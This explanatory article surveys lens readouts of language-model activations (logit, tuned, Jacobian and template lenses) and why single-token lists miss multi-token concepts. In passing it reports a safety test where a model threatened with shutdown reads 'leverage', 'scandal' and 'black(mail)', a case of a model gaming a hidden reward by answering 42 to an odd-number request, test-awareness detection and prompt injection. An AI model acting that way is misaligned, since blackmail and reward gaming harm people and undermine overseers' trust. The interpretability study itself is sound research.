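# Single-word readouts of language models: why they miss complex ideas, and the alternatives

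## How a model's internal state is read as a list of words

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Between the text and the probabilities, the network computes long vectors of numbers. People can learn almost nothing by looking at these numbers directly, so interpretability researchers try to make them legible. Some of their tools convert a vector into a short list of words. For example, when a model has just read a question about the legs of a web-spinning animal, the list may contain "spider", even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

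Researchers use these lists to look for reasoning that a model never writes down, such as its recognition that a scenario is a test. A concept with no single-token name has no entry of its own, and a list doesn't show how its entries relate to each other. How much these limits matter depends on what the lists capture and how well researchers have checked this.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, usually whole words or pieces of words. A large vocabulary has around 150,000 tokens. At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, typically several thousand numbers long. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it. Within a layer, the attention mechanism brings in information from earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP)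 transforms the information at a single position. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one position is called an activation. It encodes little more than the current token in the first layers and contains the model's prediction by the last.

To make its prediction, the model first rescales the activation with a normalisation step, written norm. It then takes the inner product of the rescaled activation with each row of a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. Each inner product is the score for that row's token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

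The tools below rest on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, so that the further an activation extends along the "basketball" direction, the more strongly basketball is present. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside reviewer, gives a reason to expect this. When a model processes the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as basketball and Chicago at the token "Jordan", before it can tell which fact will be needed. Many later parts of the network may need "basketball", and many other names should produce it. One shared direction per concept is an efficient way to connect the parts that produce it with the parts that use it, like a common interface in software. This argument makes shared directions plausible, but it doesn't explain why they should line up with entries in the vocabulary, and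 the reviewer doubts that the match is one to one.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest readout dates from 2020, when a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied the model's own output step to activations from earlier layers:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The method needs no training, but it assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is only roughly true. Because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, the assumption is reasonable near the last layer and gets worse in earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden backdoors, summarises three known problems. The statistics of activations drift apart as the distance between layers grows, the readout is biased towards certain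 tokens, and it fails altogether on the open models BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to correct the coordinates by learning a translation for each layer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the translated state as $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, which replaces $h_\ell$. Training chooses the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the model's actual output. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

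That objective is a problem because it trains the map to predict the output wherever it can, including at layers where the model has not yet computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares the lenses on a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way up the network. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only word fragments below them. In the first third of the network, the learned matrix had almost no effect, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in prediction came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

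### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced a third readout in the same paper. It uses cause and effect where the tuned lens uses correlation. Change an activation by a tiny amount, let the change pass through the remaining layers, and see how the final activation moves. To first order the relation is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it completely. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages this matrix over many cases:

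$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over the position $t$ of the change, over that position and every later one $t'$, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. (In their main experiments the team measured the effect one layer short of the end, because the last layer sometimes added noise.) The result is one square matrix per layer. Reading an activation then takes a single multiplication before the usual output step:

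$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The J-lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. On the planet question, the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" from lower to higher layers.

A derivative and a map fitted by regression are both linear approximations of the same thing. The reviewer argues that the derivative should do better because a regression picks up everything that tends to follow from a concept. If a model is processing basketball now, for example, the regression will include whatever later layers usually compute from it. An infinitesimal change is too small to set off that further computation, so the derivative stays closer to what the activation contains at the moment.

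### What the averaging does

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both a concept's general tendency to come out as a word and the concept's particular role in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts to keep the general tendency and cancel out the prompt-specific role.

Take a model whose activations have only two numbers and whose vocabulary has three tokens. The rows of $W_U$ are (2, 0) for "spider", (0, 2) for "eight" and (−1, −1) for "the". The activation of interest is $h = (0.2,\ 1.0)$. Suppose the Jacobians on two prompts are

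$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 \\ 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \tfrac{1}{2}(J_A + J_B) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Prompt A asks for a number of legs, so a stronger spider component also pushes towards "eight". In prompt B it pushes away from "eight". Leaving out the norm step, which here would change the scale but not the ranking, the scores are:

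| Readout | "spider" | "eight" | "the" | Top token and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens ($W_U h$) | 0.4 | 2.0 | −1.2 | "eight", 80% |
| Jacobian of prompt A alone | 3.0 | 2.2 | −2.6 | "spider", 69% |
| Jacobian of prompt B alone | 3.0 | −1.8 | −0.6 | "spider", 97% |
| Averaged Jacobian | 3.0 | 0.2 | −1.6 | "spider", 93% |

The logit lens gets the wrong word because this layer stores "spider" in the second coordinate, but the output step reads it from the first. The averaged Jacobian moves it from the second coordinate to the first. Averaging cancels the push towards or away from "eight", which differs between the two prompts, and keeps the push towards "spider", which is the same in both.

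Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out in general which directions survive. For a direction $v$ of length one, the strength with which the averaged matrix responds is a product of three factors:

$$\|J v\| = \rho_c(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;a(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect on individual prompts. The factors $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$, both between 0 and 1, measure how consistent the effect is across later token positions and across contexts, respectively. In the toy model, the second coordinate has an effect of length 1.80 on each prompt and 1.5 after averaging, so its context coherence $\rho_c$ is $1.5/1.80 \approx 0.83$. The J-lens therefore gives more weight to concepts with large, stable effects, such as the topic of a document, and less to anything that changes from word to word or whose effect depends on a rule set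 elsewhere in the text (the paper's example is an announcement that today is "opposite day").

In real networks too, averaging cancels most of the signal, but a few nameable concepts survive because the maps from different prompts are similar for those concepts. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted the lens to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. Across a span of 39 layers, the averaged map captured little of the activation as a whole, and its top token matched the model's final output in 2 percent of cases. The same map still preserved "Italy" from a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot.

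*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a rival account of what the average means, interpreting the readout as an expectation over the outputs that the model is heading towards. Ostrow and colleagues object that the derivation assumes Gaussian activations, whereas the activations of real models have heavy tails and extreme outliers. In both accounts, the readout concerns what the model might go on to output, not necessarily the next token.

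### The J-space

The product $W_U J_\ell$ has one row per token. Each row is a direction in activation space, called that token's J-lens vector. In the toy model, the vector for "spider" is (0, 3), and its inner product with $h$ is 3.0, the score in the table. A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap, and any activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways.

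Gurnee and colleagues therefore ask for a sparse sum with no negative terms:

$$h \approx \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $S$ is a small set of tokens, $v_i$ are their J-lens vectors and $k$ is the number of tokens allowed. The J-space is the set of all activations that such a sum can express exactly. The gradient pursuit algorithm searches for a good sum by adding vectors step by step and refitting the coefficients. The resulting sum is the J-space component of the activation, and the rest of the activation is the remainder.

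The team usually allows up to 25 vectors. They arrived at this number by adding J-lens vectors until another one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the first third of the network, they reached this point almost immediately. Between roughly 38 and 92 percent of the network's depth, they reached it at a median of about 25 vectors. They call this band the workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain puts selected information in a shared store that many processes can use.

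Several of the twenty-five vectors can relate to a single idea, so they don't represent 25 separate thoughts. After a model had read only the word "shark", its readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When it read a long list of unrelated words, the readout at any one comma contained only about six of the words it had read so far. The J-space is also a small part of the model's internal state. The decomposition never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions achieved.

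### Swapping one concept for another

A readout that looks sensible may still have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. The swap tests this. Put the J-lens vectors of a source token and a target token side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$, and let $c = V^{\dagger}h$ be the two coefficients that best express the activation in terms of them ($V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$). Then exchange the two coefficients:

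$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ switches the entries of $c$. If the vectors for "spider" and "ant" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (2.0, 0.1, 0.7) would become (0.1, 2.0, 0.7). Whatever lies outside the plane of the two vectors stays as it was.

The best-known case is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" at the middle layers. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the top answer became "6". They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, which require the model to infer an unstated intermediate and then look up a fact about it, each time swapping the intermediate for a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the new intermediate became the top answer in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested,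 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17 percent. This suggests that the intermediate swap doesn't work simply because the "spider" vector contains some "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth. A swap can also change the words the model writes before the planned word. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "night", the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". After a swap to "light", it wrote "the morning light".

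Swaps also fail often. The team tested the same exchange on prompts that ask different things about one item, for example swapping "China" in for "France" when the prompts ask for France's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen such question types, covering countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 trials succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept appeared only weakly in the readout, especially for number words. Some uses of a concept also bypass the J-space. When "French" was swapped in for "Spanish" on prompts containing a Spanish passage, the model gave French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

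### A small share of the variance with most of the effect

Since the J-space component is so small, the rest of the activation might serve the same function just as well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this using concept vectors built without the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered the request "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

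They next asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped along each part in turn. Swaps along the J-space component brought the target into the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. Swaps along the remainder did so in 5 percent, and in none once the team held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values. Swaps along pure J-lens vectors did so in 88 percent. Two features of the design help produce the large gap between the two parts. The lens picks out directions by their effect on output words, which gives the J-space component some built-in advantage in naming things. The team also rescaled every change to the same size, so the figures compare the two parts at equal strength rather than at their natural strengths.

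The two-hop version of the test is more telling because the model never outputs the concept being tested. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-space component of an independently estimated intermediate changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. When the J-space coordinates were held fixed, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6 percent. Ostrow and colleagues resolve the apparent paradox by proving that a direction that survives the averaging can explain any share of the variance, so a large or small share does not show how important the direction is.

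The pattern does not hold for every task. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) made the same split on a task where a full swap drives the model's acceptance rate to zero. Swapping only the J-space component left the rate between 0.450 and 0.467, whether the decomposition used 5 vectors or 200. Swapping only the complement reproduced the full effect every time. The readout at the decisive position showed relevant-looking words like "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", but the information that determined the outcome lay outside them.

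### What replications have found

The claim that the J-lens beats its predecessors rests on six sets of prompts assembled by Gurnee and colleagues. Each prompt has a known one-token intermediate that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output, and the researchers counted how often each lens placed that token near the top of its list. On Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens came first on all six sets, narrowly on two-hop questions and by a wide margin on four others, including multilingual prompts and rhymes. Swaps made with the J-lens also worked more often than those made with the other two lenses.

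An independent test on GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019, seems to show the opposite. The tester used 60 held-out prompts to check how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would output next. On GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers, and at the remaining layer the two differed by one rank. The J-lens was first fitted on only 30 text sequences, but refitting it on 150 did not change the result.

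The two results conflict less than they appear to from the headline numbers. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens the worst of the three at predicting the next token, the only comparison in which it came last. They count this as a strength, because a lens that predicts the output well tends to skip the steps that lead there. Wang and Reid also reject agreement with the final output as a test of a lens. A second GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. The J-lens also did worse at ranking the tokens one to five places further on, even though its average includes later positions to capture such effects. But those tokens all appear in the text. The GPT-2 test included no search for intermediate words that go unstated, and no swaps, so it leaves the main claim untested at that model size.

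Model size seems to matter as well as the metric. *JLence*, a small reproduction run on a single Mac, also measured agreement with the model's own top token. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens tied or won in the middle layers. On the 7B version, the J-lens led in those layers, with 10.7 percent agreement against 2.7 percent at layer 19. It also led on Gemma-2-9b. But size alone doesn't seem to explain the results, because the J-lens came last on this measure on Sonnet 4.5, presumably a much larger model.

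The same project reproduced the France-to-China swap across capital, language, continent and currency, but less precisely than in the original. On Gemma-2-9b, the swap also changed the answer for Germany's capital to Beijing, so the edit was something like "European country to China". The Spanish-to-French swap also made the model continue in French, whereas the Claude models had continued in Spanish. The project attributes both failures to scale, which is possible, but its fits used far less text than Anthropic's, which could also explain them.

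The commissioned review reports a larger attempt, on Qwen3.6-27B with 25 prompts for the fit. The reviewer accepts the central claim, that models keep intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly reach, and replicated the multilingual and misspelling tests. The test of naming a chosen item showed a weak effect in the expected direction. The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of experimental error or the weaker model. On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. This raises the smuggling worry again, and the reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris lie too close together in activation space. The evidence that swaps act on a real intermediate step is therefore strong for the Claude models and much weaker for other models. Simple readouts transfer to other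 models more readily. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, a public demonstration, shows "spiders" at the top of the list when a Qwen model answers the web-spinning question, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies the method to models that process images.

The J-lens gives noisy readouts in the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the early layers contain nothing to name or the lens fails to find it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* partly answers this by showing that the J-lens missed at least some content in the early layers of larger models. The R-lens treats some of the network's nonlinear steps as constants while computing the derivatives, so fewer errors build up as it works back to the early layers. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not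 show it until layer 14. At the token "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens placed the word below rank 1,000. The change did not improve the readouts for the smallest models.

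## Concepts that have no one-token name

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it cannot score a concept whose name is not in the vocabulary, however strongly the model represents that concept. The logit lens and the tuned lens share this restriction because they use the same unembedding matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists this restriction first among the Jacobian lens's limitations.

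The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines what a readout can name. Most tokenizers keep common strings whole and split rarer ones, regardless of meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from the open model Llama 2. Its tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and it splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 has 128,000, so a concept may have an entry in one model's readout and none in another's.

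Computing the missing vector is harder than it sounds. The probability that a model writes a two-token word after a context $x$ is

$$P(w_1 w_2 \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x)\; P(w_2 \mid x, w_1)$$

The model computes the second factor at a later step, after receiving $w_1$ as input. Differentiating this factor with respect to the present activation therefore requires sampling the first piece, which the J-lens never does.

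### How tokens and concepts come apart

The most obvious mismatch occurs when the tokenizer splits a word into pieces. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage", "scandal" and "black". "Black" is the start of "blackmail", the word an auditor would most want to see. On a question with photosynthesis as an unstated intermediate step, the lens showed only "phot". The first piece can be even shorter. Gurnee and colleagues examined a component that helps turn the concept of a game into the French word "jeu", and its output read as the letter "j" in several scripts.

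The first token of a concept's name may also begin many other phrases. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a description of an event horizon to complete, which required the concept of a black hole as an intermediate step. The J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could also be the start of "black coffee".

Each word in a phrase may have its own token even when the phrase has none. One example is "prompt injection", an attack that plants misleading text or instructions in material a model reads. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, the readout included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". The list doesn't show that "prompt" belongs with "injection" rather than with "fraud". The two words do at least hint at what the phrase means. Feucht and colleagues point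 to idioms such as "break a leg", which a reader would still have to know after grouping the words correctly.

Other concepts may have no word that comes close, so their direction overlaps slightly with many token vectors. If a concept adds 0.05 to the scores of 400 related tokens, while the scores of unrelated tokens vary by 0.2 for other reasons, the related tokens together carry a clear signal. But a ranking shows only the highest individual scores, and those will be mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues found directions with such flat profiles when they applied the J-lens to features, which are directions that a separate network had learned from the model's activations. One feature was active on the loop variable in code that counts down, but its top tokens had nothing to do with loops. On a measure of how peaked the scores are, it scored 0.3, compared with 20.9 for a feature whose top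 tokens were forms of the word "limit". A flat profile is hard to interpret because it could come from a concept that the vocabulary lacks or from bookkeeping that the model would never put into words.

Conversely, one token can stand for several concepts. "Fictional" appeared in the readout early in the blackmail test, apparently because the model had detected signs that the scenario was made up. It also appears after the model has played a character, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it might appear in an ordinary conversation about novels. This ambiguity can affect their simple detector of test awareness, which compares the scores of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of a hundred unrelated words. Ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude. Ambiguity may be part of the reason the other six did not, though a model can also fail to detect that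 it is being tested. The team suggests using more words and having a language model filter out uses unrelated to testing.

### Whole words inside the model

Most of the evidence suggests that models treat a long word as more than a string of tokens, so a list of its tokens would not fully describe how they represent it. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 English words of two or more tokens and made nonsense words by swapping tokens between words, keeping each token in its usual position. They then tried to distinguish the real words from the nonsense words using Llama 2's activations and a classifier that looks up the most similar known examples. The classifier was 89 percent accurate at the last token of the word but only 61 percent accurate at the second-to-last, so the signal depends on the word being complete and not merely on familiar sequences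 of tokens.

The same team next tested whether the activation at a word's last piece represents the whole word. They split single-token words into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At the best layer, the last piece's activation was closer to the whole word's input vector than to any other token's for more than 80 percent of words. Words that always take several tokens have no such vector, so the team instead inserted the last piece's activation into a new prompt for repeating a word. From that single activation, Llama 2 wrote out all the pieces in 64 percent of cases at the best layers. For 22.6 percent of the words, it failed from every layer. The model may have no whole-word representation of these, or the repetition prompt may fail to bring it out.

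Feucht and colleagues found a trace of the same process using linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recover nearby tokens from an activation. At the last token of a name or a long word, the probes quickly became unable to recover the preceding tokens, and even the current one, within the early layers. Other tokens did not show this drop. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", the model seems to overwrite the two separate words with a representation of the films. The team then searched ordinary text for sequences that show this erasure, hoping to list a model's implicit vocabulary. The search found fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words in the text for Llama 2, and about 0.1 percent for Llama 3. Whole-word representations therefore seem to be common, but nobody has a list of the ones missing from a lens's vocabulary.

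Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how the pieces combine. They compared split words that share a piece but differ in how well the model reconstructs them. Llama 2 rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". They copied the output of one early attention step from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. Over about 6,400 pairs that share the last piece, this closed 53 percent of the gap. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1 percent, while copying the MLP output from the same layer closed 53 percent. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. They found the same roles for attention and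 the MLP in all twelve models they tested.

A model can fail to assemble a word from its pieces, and where the word is split matters. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" led to the same kind of continuation as leaving it whole. Splitting it into "advance" and "d" led to continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word. Busigin and Pinter could test only words that also exist as single tokens, because they needed to compare the split and unsplit versions. It is still unknown whether the same mechanism handles technical terms and names that always take several tokens.

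Researchers also disagree over whether the model looks up whole words or builds them. Kaplan and colleagues favour a lookup in an "inner lexicon" stored in the MLP layers. When they removed the few MLP updates that matched the full word, recovery of the word fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing random updates had little effect. Busigin and Pinter object that a lookup should switch on at a threshold. When they gradually increased the MLP's contribution, the match with the whole word improved smoothly instead. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) also supports gradual construction, reporting that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word before the full word. The question matters for readouts because researchers could in principle list every entry in a fixed lexicon, but not everything a model could compose.

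All these experiments concern words the model reads, but the lens is most useful for concepts the model infers without reading or writing them. Gong and colleagues tested such concepts by building vectors for whole phrases and swapping one for another on prompts that only implied the concept. The answer that fitted the new concept entered the model's top ten in 28 to 61 percent of trials across five models, compared with at most 5 percent for random directions. Top ten is a lenient standard, but the difference suggests that models use representations of whole phrases in reasoning steps they don't write out.

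### Countries, months, animals and numbers

The lens may miss even a concept that has its own token, if the token's vector is not the direction the model works with. The swaps across sixteen types of question show how much this can vary. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Each of the four categories had 48 trials, covering four questions and twelve ordered pairs of items. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for number words. Months and animals accounted for the other 34 successes, with more from months. The overall rate of 40 percent therefore describes none of the categories well. The country result is also limited, because all 48 trials use the same four countries.

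When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original item and ranked the intended answer lower. Some failed edits were therefore in the right direction but too weak, which is why doubling their strength helped. Swaps also succeeded more often when the original item had appeared more strongly in the readout, where countries were strongest and number words weakest.

Gurnee and colleagues leave open two explanations for the numbers. The model may compute with small integers outside the workspace, in circuits that don't need a widely shared representation. Or it may have a shared representation of "four" that points in a different direction from the J-lens vector for the token "four". The second explanation is a form of the vocabulary limit in which the J-lens has a vector for the word, but the wrong one.

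Other experiments in the same paper show that number swaps can work. When a model had to report the length of a line of text, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the readout and the same swap had no effect. The model evidently tracked the width in both cases, so at least some numerical processing bypasses the J-space.

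An arithmetic problem gave a similarly mixed result. Sonnet 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which is 49. Swapping the intermediate result 21 for 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) the top answer, but swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect. These two numbers appear in the prompt, as the number words did in the 48 failed trials, which favours the first explanation. But swapping the country names worked well, even though they appeared in their prompts too.

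Comparing the multiplication with the final addition in the same sum gives some support to the second explanation. The readout contained "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70. No single token means "add seven". The 7 never appeared as a named component, and swapping its vector made the expected answer more likely, but not the most likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may have fused the operation and the number into one concept for which the lens has no token.

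The two explanations are hard to separate with the lens alone, because anything that doesn't line up with the token vectors falls outside the J-space by definition, whatever its role in the model. A better test would find the direction for "four" by another method and swap along it on all four questions. If one direction redirected every answer, the model would have a shared representation that the lens misses. If each question needed its own direction, separate circuits would be the better explanation.

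### Putting the pieces back together

One defense of the lens is that people are good at completing fragments. Anyone who reads "black" next to "leverage" and "scandal" in a transcript about an affair will think of blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues rely on this too. To suppress test awareness in the blackmail scenario, they listed relevant tokens, including "fak", "fict", "hypoth", "simul" and "synth". They chose tokens they considered unambiguous from those that had appeared in the readouts, and they already knew what they were looking for. Elsewhere, "hypoth" could just as well begin "hypothesis", and "synth" could begin "synthesizer".

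Gong and colleagues gave a language model, in place of a human reader, the original prompt and the correct first token of a concept. The model produced the rest of the concept exactly in 89.9 percent of cases. This is encouraging, but the prompts had been written to imply the concept, so some of the success may come from the prompt rather than the token. The test also left out the hardest part, identifying which of the many tokens in a readout is the start of something longer.

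When the model had to choose its own starting points from the J-lens ranking, it proposed the correct concept at any layer in only 30 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the model under study. With the R-lens, a variant that reads early layers better, the range was 43 to 76 percent. Recognising the correct concept was much easier. When the researchers added it to the list of candidates, their scoring method ranked it in the top ten in at least 80 percent of cases. The main difficulty is proposing the correct concept, so the method is much more useful for checking a suspicion than for finding something unexpected.

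An experiment with an automated auditor shows the same weakness on larger ideas. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge eighteen claims about what a model was thinking in six transcripts, using lists of 25 tokens at positions it chose. On four transcripts it did about as well as an auditor that had free-text descriptions of the activations. It did worse on a transcript in which a model had seen a reward for even numbers and then answered 42 when a user asked for an odd one. When judging a claim about whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal, the auditor found "reward", "contestant" and "rejection" in the lists and called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive". Its average score on that transcript was 4.5 out of 10, compared with 10 for the auditor with descriptions. The answer key came from findings made with those descriptions, which gave that auditor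 an advantage. Still, the first auditor's caution was reasonable, since many thoughts could produce those three words.

Adding or averaging the vectors for a concept's pieces works less well than combining the pieces in one's head. Both operations ignore order, so "black" and "hole" give the same result as "hole" and "black". Gong and colleagues tested how well the pieces identify the original word, using 500 words that have their own token. They split each word in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and tried to pick out the original word's J-lens vector from all 500. They succeeded in 23 to 67 percent of cases using the average of the two pieces, and in 29 to 58 percent using the first piece alone. Using a vector taken from the model after it had processed the pieces in order, they succeeded in at least 98 percent. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens gets worse as words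 get longer, and that averaging the scores of a word's pieces does not help.

A reader who guesses every word correctly still has no direction to intervene on, and so cannot check whether the model uses the concept. When Claude had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the vectors for the full names Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed its answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the first pieces, "tch" and "beeth", did not. The full-name vectors came from an extension called the template lens, which derives a vector for a whole word from passages that lead up to it.

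## Readouts extended to long words and phrases

The Jacobian lens takes little compute because one averaged matrix per layer gives a vector for every token at once. This doesn't work for phrases, because the model computes the probability of "hole" only after it has received "black" as input. Each opening, such as "black", therefore needs its own run, with that opening appended to the context. Testing 10,000 openings on 1,000 prompts would take ten million runs, and in most of them the appended words would make no sense.

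Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't compute derivatives for phrases. An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two substitutes. The template lens estimates a word's vector from examples in which the model is about to output it. The oracle lens is a second model trained to propose phrases for a given activation.

### The template lens

The team starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages that lead up to $w$ and stop just before it, without using $w$. The passages vary in topic, framing and register, so that ideally they share only the word that comes next. The team runs the model under study on these passages and averages its activations at the last position, separately for each layer, to get $\mu_w$.

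Part of $\mu_w$ has nothing to do with the word, because it would turn up at the end of any such passage. The team removes this part by subtracting $\mu$, the mean over all the passages. They then whiten the difference, which means multiplying it by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Whitening shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot for many reasons, and enlarges those in which they vary little. The small constant $\lambda$ stops directions with almost no variance from dominating. A word's score is the inner product of an activation with $t_w$, and swaps work as they do with J-lens vectors.

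Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25. With $\lambda = 0$, whitening multiplies the first coordinate by 0.25 and the second by 4. The activation to read is $h = (3,\ 0.5)$.

| | "blackmail" | "negotiation" |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_w - \mu$ | (1, 1) | (2, −0.5) |
| Score without whitening | 3.5 | 5.75 |
| Template $t_w$ | (0.25, 4) | (0.5, −2) |
| Score with whitening | 2.75 | 0.5 |

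Without whitening, "negotiation" scores higher because its mean and the activation are both large in the first coordinate. But that coordinate varies so much that a large value there is weak evidence for any word. Whitening gives more weight to the second coordinate, where the activation is on the same side as "blackmail" and opposite "negotiation". Setting $\lambda$ to 0.25 would narrow the gap between the scores, to 1.71 against 0.91, without changing their order.

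### Why examples can replace a derivative

The formula contains no derivatives, yet Gurnee and colleagues argue that it approximates what the J-lens would compute. They rely on Stein's lemma, which holds for a smooth function $g$ of a Gaussian variable $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]$$

Let $x$ be the activation and $g(x)$ the probability that $w$ comes next. The left side is then an average gradient, close to the J-lens vector if $w$ is a single token. Weighting each activation by the probability of $w$ gives $p_w(\mu_w - \mu)$ on the right side, where $p_w$ is how often $w$ occurs overall. The right side is therefore the template multiplied by a constant, apart from the $\lambda$ term. It can also be computed when $w$ is several tokens long, so the same method works for "photosynthesis".

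The assumptions hold only loosely. Activations are not Gaussian, and Ostrow and colleagues objected to the same assumption in a different derivation of the J-lens. The probability of $w$ depends on more than one activation, since later layers also read from earlier positions. The J-lens differentiates the final activation rather than the probability, and it includes effects on later positions. Passages written to end in a particular word are also an unusual sample of text.

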